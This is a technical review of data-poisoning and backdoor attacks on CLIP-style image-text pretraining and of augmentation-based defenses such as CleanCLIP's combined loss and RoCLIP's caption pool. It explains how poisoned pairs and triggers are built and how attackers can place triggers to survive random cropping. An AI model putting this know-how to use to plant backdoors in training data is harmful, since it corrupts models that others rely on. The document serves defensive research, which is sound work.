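# Augmentation-based defenses against poisoning of CLIP-style image-text pretraining

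## How CLIP learns from web pairs and how a few false pairs mislead it

Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training (CLIP) trains neural networks on images and their captions from the web. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a vector, and training makes the vectors of an image and its caption similar. Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced the method in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), using 400 million pairs from public internet sources. Their best model correctly classified 76.2% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labeled training images.

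Web-scale training data comes from people the developers do not know. An attacker who gets false pairs into the training set (data poisoning) can cause the model to misread one chosen image, or every image that carries a hidden signal. One family of defenses uses data augmentation, which randomly changes an image or text in ways that should keep its meaning. Some simply train on the changed pairs. Others add losses that compare images only with images and texts only with texts, or that match images to captions other than their own. Most of the evidence for these defenses comes from all or part of Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a set of about 3 million web pairs. Models in practical use train on hundreds of millions or billions of pairs, so the defenses' practical value depends on whether the results hold at that scale.

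### The contrastive loss

The image encoder is a vision transformer or a convolutional network such as ResNet-50, and the text encoder is a transformer. A linear projection maps each encoder's output into a shared space, where the model scales every vector to length 1. The inner product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which lies between −1 and 1.

Training proceeds in batches of N pairs. The model computes the similarity of every image in the batch with every caption, which gives N × N numbers. N of them belong to true pairs and the other N² − N to mismatches. The contrastive loss rewards high similarity in the true pairs relative to the mismatches. Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, write it as follows, with $I_j$ and $T_j$ for the vectors of the j-th image and the j-th caption:

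$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)
$$

The first sum treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the N captions as options, and the second sum does the same for each caption with the N images. The temperature τ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Radford's team started τ at 0.07, let training adjust it, and used batches of 32,768 pairs.

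A batch of three pairs is enough to see the arithmetic. Suppose that a half-trained model produces these similarities, and that τ is 0.1:

| | "a deer in a field" | "a red truck" | "a ripe banana" |
|---|---|---|---|
| deer photo | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| truck photo | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| banana photo | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

For the deer photo, the three exponentials are exp(5) = 148.4, exp(2) = 7.4 and exp(1) = 2.7. Its own caption's share of their sum is 148.4/158.5, or 0.94, so the loss term is −ln 0.94, about 0.07. The truck photo has a share of 0.71 and a term of 0.35, and the banana photo has a share of 0.99 and a term of 0.01. The same calculation down the columns gives terms of 0.14, 0.17 and 0.01 for the three captions. The loss of the batch is the mean of the six terms, about 0.13. The truck photo contributes most because it lies almost as close to the deer caption as to its own. The next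 training step therefore mainly moves it away from the deer caption and towards its own.

According to *Generative Models* (2026), the supervision comes solely from the identity of the pairs. An image and a caption count as a match because they appear together in the data, and nothing in the formula tests whether the caption describes the image.

### Classification and the measures of accuracy

To classify images with the trained model, a user writes a short text for each class, typically "A photo of a {label}", and assigns each image to the class whose text vector is closest to the image's vector. If the three captions above were class texts, the deer photo would go to the deer class, because its similarity to that text is 0.5, compared with 0.2 and 0.1 for the other two. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no further training, and zero-shot accuracy is the share of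 test images classified correctly. Radford and colleagues found that the template raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare class name, and that averaging the text vectors of 80 differently worded templates added another 3.5 points. These templates are public, so an attacker can copy them.

The other common measure is the linear probe, in which researchers freeze the image encoder and train a linear classifier on its vectors using labeled images. A linear probe measures only the quality of the image vectors, whereas zero-shot accuracy also depends on how well the image and text vectors align.

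CC3M yields weak models. Bansal and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 model they trained on CC3M reached about 19% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, against 59.6% for the public CLIP model with the same type of encoder and 400 million training pairs. Researchers are thus testing defenses on models that are far less accurate than the ones the defenses are meant to protect.

### How an attacker forms the pairs

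Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to study poisoning of models that learn from images and text together. Their attacker can add a small number of pairs to the training data, which requires only the ability to post images online, but cannot control how anyone later uses the model. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, assume the same and add that the attacker knows the architecture and training settings but cannot change them, and that poisoned pairs make up at most 1% of the data.

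In targeted poisoning the attacker chooses one image x′ and a wrong class y′, collects captions that fit y′, and pairs the image with each of them:

$$
\mathcal{P}=\{(x',c): c\in \text{caption set of } y'\}
$$

The training set then consists of the clean pairs plus 𝒫, and the number of captions determines the number of poisoned pairs. To get captions, Carlini and Terzis either searched the training data for ones that contain the class name or used the 80 public templates. The search is crude, and for "basketball" it also returns a caption about a hoop without a net beside a rural house. But most of the captions it returns fit the class, which is enough for the attack to work.

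Varying the captions also helps an attacker who wants an image misclassified. The model can lower the loss on a false pair by moving the image vector towards the caption vector or the caption vector towards the image vector, but only the first helps the attacker. When one image is paired with many different captions, moving the image vector is easier than moving all the caption vectors.

A false pair has a large influence while the model does not yet fit it, as the small batch above shows. Suppose the deer photo is paired with a second truck caption, and their similarity is 0.2. The similarities in the photo's row are then 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The share of the assigned caption is 0.42, compared with 0.94 for the true pair, and the loss term is 0.86, compared with 0.07. The derivative of this loss term with respect to the pair's own similarity is −(1 − p)/τ, where p is the share, so the false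 pair pulls photo and caption together about nine times as hard as the true pair would. In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, the target image came from outside the training data, so no copy of it with a true caption pulled the other way. Other deer photos did so only indirectly.

A backdoor attack uses a different image for each poisoned pair and puts the same trigger t on all of them:

$$
\mathcal{P}=\{(x_i\oplus t,\,c): c\in \text{caption set of } y',\ x_i\in \text{a set of ordinary images}\}
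$$

The trigger is the only thing that these images share, so the model comes to associate it with the captions of y′. The model should then assign any image with the trigger to that class, including images that the attacker had never seen during training. In a model with a poison rate of 0.01%, Carlini and Terzis measured an average similarity of about 0.1 between the vectors of random clean images, and of 0.78 between those of random images with the trigger. Bansal and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between an image and its triggered copy was about 0.8 in a clean model but only about 0.2 in a poisoned one, although almost all of the copy's pixels still showed the same object.

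For backdoors, the attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's class. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) excludes images that already belong to that class, since they would inflate the rate. For targeted poisoning, the rate is based on target images, so there are necessarily fewer trials. Carlini and Terzis trained 32 models and counted those that misclassified the target as intended. Yang and colleagues saved computing time by poisoning 16 target images in a single training run, so each image accounts for 6.25 percentage points of their success rate.

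### Four standard backdoors

Tests of defenses for CLIP mostly use four backdoors, all of which come from work on ordinary image classifiers:

- Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, used a small visible patch, and their classifier read stop signs as speed-limit signs once a sticker was on them.
- Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended a faint pattern into the image, the origin of the trigger now called Blended.
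- Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, warped the whole image slightly and smoothly, a change that machines detect easily and people rarely notice.
- Turner and colleagues left the true label on every poisoned image, so that a person who compares image and label finds nothing wrong; attacks of this kind are label-consistent.

Bansal's group adapted all four attacks to captions. Their patch is a randomly placed 16 × 16 square of random pixels, and their Blended image is 80% original and 20% noise. For these two attacks and the warp, they replaced the caption with one such as "a photo of a banana". For the label-consistent attack, they put the patch on images whose captions already mentioned a banana and left the text alone. With 1,500 poisoned pairs among 3 million (0.05%) and no defense, the success rates were 99.9% for the patch, 99.5% for Blended, 99.2% for the warp and 83.6% for the label-consistent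 attack.

The last figure is surprising because Turner and colleagues had found that a plain trigger on correctly labeled images hardly works against a supervised classifier. Even at 25% poisoning, the attack passed a success rate of 50% for only one class. They explained that the classifier can recognize the object without the trigger and so has little need to rely on it. To make the attack work, they first had to distort the images so that they were harder to recognize. Bansal and colleagues did not need to do this, possibly because a model with 19% accuracy recognizes bananas poorly, which leaves the patch as the easier cue. If so, a model trained on much more data might be less susceptible to this attack, though none of these experiments tests that.

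### What three and three hundred pairs achieve

Carlini and Terzis experimented on CC3M and on a subset of 15 million pairs from YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. They used an open-source implementation of CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder and trained it for 30 epochs (passes through the data) with a batch size of 1,024. For targeted poisoning, they randomly chose target images from CC3M's validation set and wrong classes from ImageNet, and inserted between 1 and 512 poisoned pairs. Their backdoor was a checkerboard patch of 16 × 16 pixels in the upper left corner, covering less than 1% of the image.

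Later works often cite the two poison rates from this study, 0.0001% and 0.01%, as sufficient for an attack. The success rates that belong to them are more modest than the word suggests:

| Attack | Poisoned pairs | All pairs | Poison rate | Zero-shot success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 3 | 3 million | 0.0001% | 40% | Carlini and Terzis |
| Targeted | 15 | 15 million | 0.0001% | 20% | Carlini and Terzis |
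| Patch backdoor | 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 50% | Carlini and Terzis |
| Patch backdoor | 75 | 3 million | 0.0025% | 95% | Bansal and colleagues |
| Patch backdoor | 300 | 3 million | 0.01% | 98% | Bansal and colleagues |

With three false pairs, the attack had a measured success rate of 40%, with a statistical margin of about 17 points in either direction because only 32 models were tested. This is still a serious result, since three captions were sometimes enough to move an image into one of 1,000 classes. Ordinary testing did not reveal the attack, as none of the poisoned models had a significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than a clean one.

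The two rows with 300 backdoor pairs have the same dataset and poison rate, but their success rates are 50% and 98%. Bansal and colleagues trained for 64 epochs instead of 30 and in batches of 128 instead of 1,024. They wrote captions in the style of the texts used for zero-shot classification, whereas Carlini and Terzis deliberately used only captions from the training data for their backdoors. The patch and its position also differ, and Bansal's group always used banana as the target class. The published numbers don't show which of these differences matters most. The poison rate alone does not determine how strong an attack is, so a defense that stops 300 pairs in one set-up may have been tested against a much weaker attack than a defense that stops 300 pairs in another.

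Training one model took Carlini and Terzis roughly 100 GPU-hours on CC3M and 600 on the YFCC subset. Their backdoor results at three poison rates took about 10,000 GPU-hours. To test more conditions with less compute, they used the backdoor z-score, which needs only eight models per condition. It measures how much more similar triggered images are to one another than clean images usually are, relative to the usual spread in similarity among clean images. By this measure, a 2 × 2 pixel patch had no effect, but a 4 × 4 patch did. A model with 1 million parameters never acquired the backdoor, one with 5 million did in some runs, and one with 30 million did every time. With 75 poisoned pairs, the attack worked only if the patch was always in the same corner. Above 300 pairs, unexpectedly, placing the patch at random made the attack much stronger, and it then worked wherever the patch appeared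 at test time.

### Why no label check stops these pairs, and why so few suffice

In supervised learning, an attacker has to get wrong labels past the people who assign or review them. To test a simple form of review, Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned, by how poorly each image fitted its label. The 300 or so worst-fitting images included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whose labels were plainly wrong, and finding just one such image is enough to raise suspicion.

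False web pairs are hard to filter out because there is no fixed list of classes to check captions against, and no person reads the data before training. Mismatches are also common without any attacker. Radford and colleagues describe photographs in YFCC whose titles are automatic file names or whose descriptions list camera settings. Automated cleaning that removes duplicate images can the hinder targeted attacks that repeat one image many times, but according to Carlini and Terzis, adding a little random noise to the image or changing a few words in the caption defeats exact duplicate removal without weakening the attack. Even a careful human reader would miss a label-consistent backdoor.

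Carlini and Terzis poison a smaller share of the training data than earlier attacks on supervised classifiers, which averaged about 1%, and Yang and colleagues repeat the comparison. At 1%, an attacker would need to poison millions of pairs in the original CLIP dataset. Carlini and Terzis attribute the lower requirement to overfitting: models fit their training data more closely than new data, this gap is larger in contrastive models than in supervised ones, and the attack needs only a few pairs that the model memorizes. The attacker can also choose the captions freely.

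The 1% figure is for clean-label attacks, in which every poisoned image keeps its correct label, whereas Carlini and Terzis used false captions. Supervised training is also fragile when the attacker can use false labels. Chen and colleagues planted a backdoor in a face-recognition system with about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000, or roughly 0.008%, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. With only 5 images, they could make the system misidentify pictures similar to one chosen picture. These poisoning rates are close to those for CLIP. Much of the difference between "about 1%" and "0.01%" therefore seems to come from whether anyone checks the labels, and less of it from the contrastive loss.

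### The augmentations

Radford and colleagues trained the original CLIP with random square crops as the only augmentation, since overfitting was not a major concern with 400 million pairs. The case for augmentation is stronger when the training set has only a few million pairs and memorization helps an attacker.

Yang and colleagues alter images with random cropping, horizontal flipping, color jitter (random shifts in color), conversion to grayscale, and blurring. Bansal and colleagues use AutoAugment, an existing set of image changes learned from data. Both groups alter captions with EDA ("easy data augmentation"), which replaces words with synonyms, swaps words' positions, and deletes words at random. "A brown deer stands in the snow" might become "a brown stag stands in the snow" or "a deer stands in the snow".

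Defenses use the changed copies in two ways. The first is to replace the originals with them in the ordinary contrastive loss, so that the model rarely sees exactly the same image and caption together twice. Cropping can also remove a patch, and blurring can weaken a faint pattern. The second is to use them in a unimodal self-supervised loss, which matches each image or text to its own changed copy and pushes it away from the others in the batch. The image part of this loss doesn't use captions, so a false caption cannot affect it directly.

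The idea has a precedent in supervised training. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) reports that CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion, reduced the success rate of a patch backdoor from 100% to 36%. However, attackers can prepare for augmentation. Turner and colleagues expected random crops and flips to hide a trigger in one corner during training, so they copied it into all four corners and mirrored the copies so that a flip leaves the overall pattern unchanged. A crop always leaves part of the pattern visible.

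## Pretraining on poisoned data with augmentation or added self-supervised losses

A defense used during pretraining has to work while the false pairs are still in the data and unidentified. Researchers have used augmented copies in two ways at this stage. Adding unimodal self-supervised losses to the contrastive loss mostly failed. Replacing the original pairs with augmented ones in the contrastive loss is simpler, and it did much better in the one comparison that tests it separately.

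### The combined objective

Bansal and colleagues write the unimodal loss as follows. As before, $I_j$ and $T_j$ are the vectors of the j-th image and caption, and a tilde marks the vector of an augmented copy:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{uni}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_j\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle T_j,\tilde T_k\rangle/\tau)}\right)
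$$

The first sum concerns images only. Its numerator contains the similarity between an image and its own augmented copy, and its denominator adds up the similarities between that image and the copies of all N images in the batch. The task is again multiple choice, but the options are augmented images instead of captions. The second sum does the same for texts, so "a brown deer stands in the snow" should lie closer to "a brown stag stands in the snow" than to the altered versions of other captions. The formula never multiplies an image vector by a text vector, so this loss does not depend on which caption belongs to which image.

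The combined objective is a weighted sum:

$$
\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{uni}}
$$

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative strength of the two parts, and Bansal's group uses 1 for both by default. The contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}$ still uses the original images and captions, and the augmented copies appear only in the unimodal part.

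A backdoor depends on the trigger and the attacker's captions occurring together. Bansal and colleagues expected this link to weaken if the model also learns from images and texts separately, because a dog photo with a trigger patch still looks mostly like other dog photos. *Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023) applies the same reasoning to targeted poisoning. To make the model classify a cat picture as a plane, training has to move the picture's embedding away from those of other cats and towards those of plane captions, which is harder if it is already close to the other cats.

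### Tests of the combined objective

Bansal and colleagues designed the objective to repair a poisoned model with clean pairs, but they also used it to pretrain models on poisoned CC3M. They used the same four attacks as in their undefended runs, again with 1,500 poisoned pairs among 3 million (0.05%).

| Attack | Success, contrastive loss alone | Success, combined objective | Zero-shot accuracy, contrastive loss alone | Zero-shot accuracy, combined objective |
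|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 99.9% | 90.7% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
| Blended | 99.5% | 99.2% | 18.3% | 18.5% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 99.2% | 88.4% | 18.8% | 16.9% |
| Label-consistent | 83.6% | 0.01% | 19.3% | 18.5% |

The Blended attack was practically unaffected. Success fell by about 10 points for the patch and the warp, but these backdoors still worked about nine times out of ten. Accuracy also fell by about 2 points, which is a lot for a model that starts at 19%. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a model trained on poisoned data still relies on the false link between trigger and class, even with the additional losses.

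The label-consistent attack is the exception, and they do not explain it. One possible reason is that its captions are true. If a picture of a banana has a patch and a caption about a banana, the model can fit the pair by recognizing the fruit, and the image loss may make that easier. If a picture of a dog has the same patch and a banana caption, the dog does not help, and the patch is the only feature such pairs share. This is conjecture, and zero-shot accuracy did not rise in that run, as it might have if the model had become better at recognizing objects in general. The table also gives only one figure per attack, with no spread over repeated runs, so it would be unwise to treat the 0.01% as dependable protection against label-consistent attacks.

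Yang and colleagues ran a second test in an appendix to the paper in which they proposed RoCLIP, a defense that matches images to captions from a changing pool. They trained a model with the combined objective on 100,000 pairs. Targeted poisoning succeeded for 4 of the 16 target images (25%) instead of 12 (75%), but the backdoor's success rate stayed at 49%.

In *Better Safe than Sorry*, Yang and colleagues describe these findings too harshly. They write that the combined objective "even increases the attack success rate" during pretraining, and cite the RoCLIP work as confirmation. But the RoCLIP appendix shows a decrease for targeted poisoning and no change for the backdoor, and all four rates in Bansal's table fell, though the rate for Blended fell only slightly. These results support the weaker claim that the combined objective doesn't reliably stop backdoors.

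### Augmented pairs in the contrastive loss

The alternative replaces $I_j$ and $T_j$ with $\tilde I_j$ and $\tilde T_j$ everywhere in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}$, without adding a new term. The alterations are new in every epoch, so 30 epochs of training use 30 different versions of each pair.

RoCLIP uses this kind of augmentation along with a caption pool, and one of its experiments tested the augmentation alone. The success rate of targeted attacks fell from 75% to 12.5% (from 12 images to 2), and that of backdoor attacks fell from 42.3% to 0.33%.

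For targeted poisoning, the two approaches differ by only 2 images out of 16, too few to say which is better. The backdoor results differ far more, at 49% with the unimodal losses and 0.33% with augmented pairs. Both figures come from the same group, and the targeted success rate without a defense is 75% in both tests, so this comparison is more informative than comparing either figure with Bansal's table.

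### Why the added losses leave the false pair intact

The difference most likely arises because the combined objective still applies the contrastive loss to the unaltered false pair, and the added term does not weaken that pair's pull. In the earlier three-pair batch, the deer photo with a false truck caption had a share of 0.42, so the loss pulled photo and caption together with a strength of (1 − 0.42)/0.1, or 5.8. If the photo has a similarity of 0.9 with its own augmented copy, and of 0.2 and 0.1 with the copies of the other two photos, its share in the unimodal loss is 0.999 and the pull is only about 0.01, which leaves that loss almost nothing to correct. The two losses also need not conflict, because the same encoder produces the vectors of the photo and its copy, so both can move towards the truck caption together and remain close to each other.

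The false pairs also do their damage early in training. Bansal and colleagues found that during ordinary training, the similarity between images and their captions rises much faster for poisoned pairs than for clean ones. In the SafeCLIP experiments in *Better Safe than Sorry*, Yang and colleagues found that at a poison rate of 0.01%, the poisoned pairs could no longer be separated from the clean ones after one epoch. An added loss that slowly improves the image vectors may therefore come too late.

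The unimodal loss may also encourage a model to learn a backdoor trigger. Bansal's group added the trigger to images already in CC3M, replacing the clean versions. The loss then compares each triggered image with an augmented copy of itself, and if the copy still shows the trigger, nothing in the loss encourages the model to ignore it. With 1,500 poisoned pairs in 3 million, the chance that any of the other 127 images in a batch carries the trigger is about 6%. The trigger therefore usually distinguishes the image from the rest of the batch, and a model can lower the unimodal loss by representing the trigger clearly. This follows from the loss formula and the batch size; nobody has measured how large the effect is.

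Bansal and colleagues report using AutoAugment for their fine-tuning runs. It mostly changes colors, rotates and shears, none of which removes a patch from the image. If they also used it in pretraining, the augmented copies of triggered images nearly always kept the trigger. Copies with the patch cropped out would be more useful, because the loss would then pull an image with the trigger towards one without it.

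Yang and colleagues give a related explanation. Poisoned images are either identical or share a trigger, so a unimodal loss gathers them into a tight cluster, which the contrastive loss can then attach to the attacker's captions more easily. Their defense counters this by matching each image with its nearest neighbor among recently seen images instead of with its own copy. When they went back to ordinary copies, the success of targeted poisoning rose from 0% to 12.5% on 1 million pairs from CC3M, 500 of them poisoned (0.05%), and to 25% on each of two other datasets. These results agree with the explanation, but the increases represent only two images on CC3M and four on each of the other datasets. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about the plain sum, because the defense keeps most suspect pairs out of the contrastive loss.

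### What a random crop can remove

Cropping is the augmentation most likely to delete a patch. How often it does so depends on the crop's size and the patch's position, both of which are easy to calculate. The following illustration does not reproduce the settings of any experiment.

For their main backdoor results, Carlini and Terzis used a 16 × 16 pixel patch in the upper left corner of the image. In a 224 × 224 image, a square crop that covers half the area has sides of 224/√2, or about 158.4 pixels, so its left and upper edges can each lie up to 65.6 pixels from those of the image. Part of the patch remains only if both distances are below 16 pixels. If all positions are equally likely, the probability of that is (16/65.6)², or about 6%, so about 94% of the crops remove the patch completely.

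A crop that covers 90% of the area has sides of 212.5 pixels and can move by only 11.5 pixels in each direction. This is less than the width of the patch, so no such crop removes it. At least 4.5 pixels remain in each direction, and Carlini and Terzis found that a patch of 4 × 4 pixels was already enough for a backdoor. The same calculation for a patch at a random position gives much lower figures:

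| Share of the image that the crop covers | Corner patch completely removed | Randomly placed patch completely removed |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 98% | 63% |
| 50% | 94% | 33% |
| 75% | 72% | 6% |
| 90% | 0% | 0% |

A patch in the corner is thus the easiest case for the defender. Bansal's group placed its patch at random, and two thirds of the half-area crops would still contain at least part of it. An attacker who knows that the model trains on crops can put the patch in the middle of the image, where every half-area crop includes it.

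Half-area crops may not be enough to stop the attack even when they remove a corner patch from 94% of the poisoned images. With 1,500 such images, about 90 would still show some of the patch in any given epoch, and Bansal and colleagues needed only 75 poisoned pairs for a success rate of 95%. The comparison is rough because their patches were whole, while most of the remaining ones here would be cut. Still, it suggests that cropping works by reducing the effective number of poisoned pairs, which an attacker can offset by adding more.

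Crops that do not remove the patch change its position and, when scaled back to full size, its dimensions. In Carlini and Terzis's experiments, varying the patch's position defeated an attack with 75 poisoned pairs but strengthened one with more than 300. Cropping might therefore weaken a small attack and strengthen a large one, though no published comparison tests this directly.

Cropping cannot remove the poison in three of the attacks. In targeted poisoning, the whole picture is the poison, so any crop of the deer photo that still shows the deer is still paired with a truck caption. The Blended pattern and the warp extend over the entire image, so every crop contains part of them. Blurring may weaken fine noise, but it does not undo a smooth distortion.

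The fall in targeted success from 12 images to 2 must then have some other cause. The obvious explanation is that the model memorizes a pair less easily when its crop, colors and caption wording change every epoch. This too is conjecture, because the RoCLIP run changed images and captions at once and does not show which changes mattered.

Attackers can also design images to exploit random cropping. *CorruptEncoder (2022)* describes a backdoor attack on contrastive learning that places an object from the target class and the trigger at chosen positions in a background image. One random crop can then contain the object and another the trigger, and a loss that matches two crops of the same image trains the encoder to give them similar embeddings. The attack needs no false caption and works through the image part of the unimodal loss. It exploits cropping because image encoders trained without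 cropping are much less useful.

### Other differences between the tests

The attacks in the RoCLIP runs were weaker. In the test of augmented pairs, the backdoor succeeded 42.3% of the time without a defense, compared with 99.9% for Bansal's patch. Augmentation reduced the 42.3% to 0.33%, but this does not show that it would stop an attack that succeeds almost every time.

Training time may also matter. In Bansal's set-up, the model processes each of the 1,500 poisoned pairs 64 times, or 96,000 exposures in total, and each exposure is another chance to learn the trigger if augmentation leaves it visible. Yang and colleagues recommend training the full RoCLIP method, which includes augmentation, for 24 epochs because longer training significantly increases attack success. The advantage of augmented pairs over unimodal losses could therefore shrink in a longer run.

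Dataset size explains less, since the combined objective failed to stop backdoors on both 100,000 and 3 million pairs. Carlini and Terzis found that 300 poisoned pairs were about equally effective in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pairs, which suggests that the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share of the dataset, at least in this range and without a defense.

The same problem arises in work on the accuracy of CLIP-style models. Fini, Astolfi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Improved baselines for vision-language pre-training* that the benefit of added self-supervised losses can be hard to separate from that of the data augmentation that comes with them. For poisoning, the clearest test would be to repeat Bansal's experiment with all four triggers and 64 epochs, once with augmented pairs in the contrastive loss alone and once with the unimodal losses added. If the first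 run stopped the patch but not the Blended pattern, cropping would be the likely reason. If it stopped both, the explanation would have to be more general, such as reduced memorization.

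## Pretraining with images matched to other captions

Augmentation varies the crop, the colors and the wording, but the augmented pairs still join the deer photo to a truck caption. RoCLIP, the defense that Yang and colleagues built around such pairs, also ignores the original captions in some epochs and gives each image the most similar caption from a caption pool, a large and changing store of caption vectors. OTCCLIP, a defense from 2025, keeps the pool but compares parts of an image with single words. Both stopped most attacks in their developers' own experiments. It is harder to establish how much they reduce accuracy, because the published figures come from different settings and partly contradict one another.

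### The RoCLIP algorithm

RoCLIP has two main settings, the size of the pool and the matching frequency K. Yang and colleagues set the pool to 2% of the dataset, which is 20,000 captions for 1 million pairs, and K to 3. Every third epoch is then a matching epoch, and the others use the ordinary contrastive loss. For each batch in a matching epoch, the training program does the following:

1. It alters every image and caption at random, with the crops, color changes and word swaps described earlier.
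2. It computes the vectors of the altered images and captions.
3. It searches the pool for the caption vector nearest to each image vector.
4. It computes the contrastive loss with these nearest captions in place of the images' own, and updates the encoders.
5. It adds the batch's own caption vectors to the end of the pool and discards the same number of the oldest ones.

The pool is a first-in-first-out queue that starts with random captions. With batches of 512, about 40 batches replace its entire contents. Its vectors therefore come from recent states of the text encoder, which matters because the encoder changes throughout training.

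"Nearest" refers to ordinary distance, but since all vectors have length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. The nearest caption is therefore also the most similar one. If n(j) denotes the pool caption nearest to the j-th altered image, the loss in a matching epoch is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{RoCLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle \tilde I_j,\tilde T_{n(j)}\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(\langle \tilde I_j,\tilde T_{n(k)}\rangle/\tau)}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle \tilde I_k,\tilde T_{n(k)}\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle \tilde I_j,\tilde T_{n(k)}\rangle/\tau)}\right)
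$$

The contrastive loss pairs each image with the caption matched to it from the pool instead of its own caption. The negatives are the captions matched to the other images in the batch. An image is almost never matched to its own caption, because each pair appears only once per epoch and its caption is added to the pool after the search.

Under this formula, two images in a batch can have the same nearest caption, which then counts as both the right answer and a wrong answer for each image. Neither image's share can exceed one half, so its loss term is at least 0.69 however good the encoders are. This probably happens most in early training, when image vectors are still poorly separated, but no published figure shows how often.

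Yang and colleagues keep the ordinary epochs because matching is unreliable while the model is still poor. A run of 24 epochs with K = 3 has 8 matching epochs and 16 ordinary ones. In the ordinary epochs, the model trains on the false pairs, and only augmentation weakens their effect. Read literally, the published pseudocode starts with two ordinary epochs. The defense therefore relies on undoing the effect of false pairs often enough, not on keeping them out of training.

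### A deer photo with truck captions in a matching epoch

Suppose an attacker has added 50 pairs that join one deer photo to truck captions, and the program reaches the pair with the caption "a red truck". It crops the photo slightly, shifts its colors and compares the resulting vector with the pool. These invented numbers show what four of the 20,000 comparisons might look like:

| Caption in the pool | Cosine similarity to the photo | Squared distance |
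|---|---|---|
| "a stag at the edge of a forest" | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| "two horses in a meadow" | 0.35 | 1.30 |
| "a blue truck on a farm road" | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| "a bowl of fruit" | 0.05 | 1.90 |

The deer photo gets the stag caption. Suppose the batch also contains a truck photo matched to the blue truck caption and a banana photo matched to the bowl of fruit caption, and the deer photo's similarities to the stag, truck and fruit captions are 0.45, 0.20 and 0.05. With τ = 0.1, the stag caption has a share of 0.91 and the truck caption a share of 0.07. The loss pulls the photo towards the stag caption with a strength of 0.9 and pushes it away from the truck caption with a strength of about 0.7. In the earlier example's ordinary epoch, the false caption pulled the same photo towards trucks with a strength of 5.8.

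The same happens to the other 49 copies of the photo, each with its own crop and nearest caption. For one epoch, the attacker's pairs become roughly correct training data about deer. The caption "a red truck" goes into the pool, where it does no harm because it describes trucks accurately and may well be matched to a truck photo.

The push away from truck captions grows as the photo moves closer to them. If the photo's similarity to the blue-truck caption had risen to 0.40 during the ordinary epochs, that caption's share would be 0.37 and the push 3.7. But above 0.45, the blue-truck caption becomes the nearest one, and the matching epoch reinforces the attack. So the defense works only if the photo is still closer to some deer caption than to every truck caption when matching begins.

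Similar reasoning applies to backdoors. If a dog photo and a car photo both carry a trigger patch and a banana caption, matching gives the first a caption about dogs and the second a caption about cars, so the patch no longer goes together with any one class. In a label-consistent backdoor, however, the patched images really do show bananas. Their nearest captions should also be about bananas, so matching leaves the link between patch and class in place.

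### The assumption about early training

Yang and colleagues justify the method by arguing that similarity should rise faster within clean pairs than within poisoned pairs during the first epochs. Thousands of deer photos have captions about deer, and the training steps for these pairs all move the encoders in much the same direction. Other pairs don't reinforce the link between a deer photo and a truck caption in this way, so the poisoned image should still be far from its claimed class when the first matching epochs begin. They tracked one case, a deer photo with 15 truck captions. The method matched it to captions from categories other than trucks, while it matched most clean images to captions from their own category.

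Bansal and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, observed the opposite in training runs with 1,500 backdoor pairs. An experiment in the RoCLIP appendix suggests that the number of poisoned pairs explains the conflict. After one epoch, Yang and colleagues ranked all pairs by similarity and set a threshold that would remove 75% of the false ones. They knew which pairs these were, which a real defender would not. The threshold also removed clean pairs:

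| False pairs in 1 million | Poison rate | Clean pairs removed together with 75% of the false ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005% | 15.7% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 44.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 98.3% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 95.8% |

If images and captions were equally similar in false and clean pairs, the filter would remove 75% of both. The assumption holds at the two lower poisoning rates, where the filter removes less than 75% of the clean pairs. It fails at the two higher rates, where the filter removes almost all the clean pairs because false pairs already tended to be more similar than clean ones after a single epoch.

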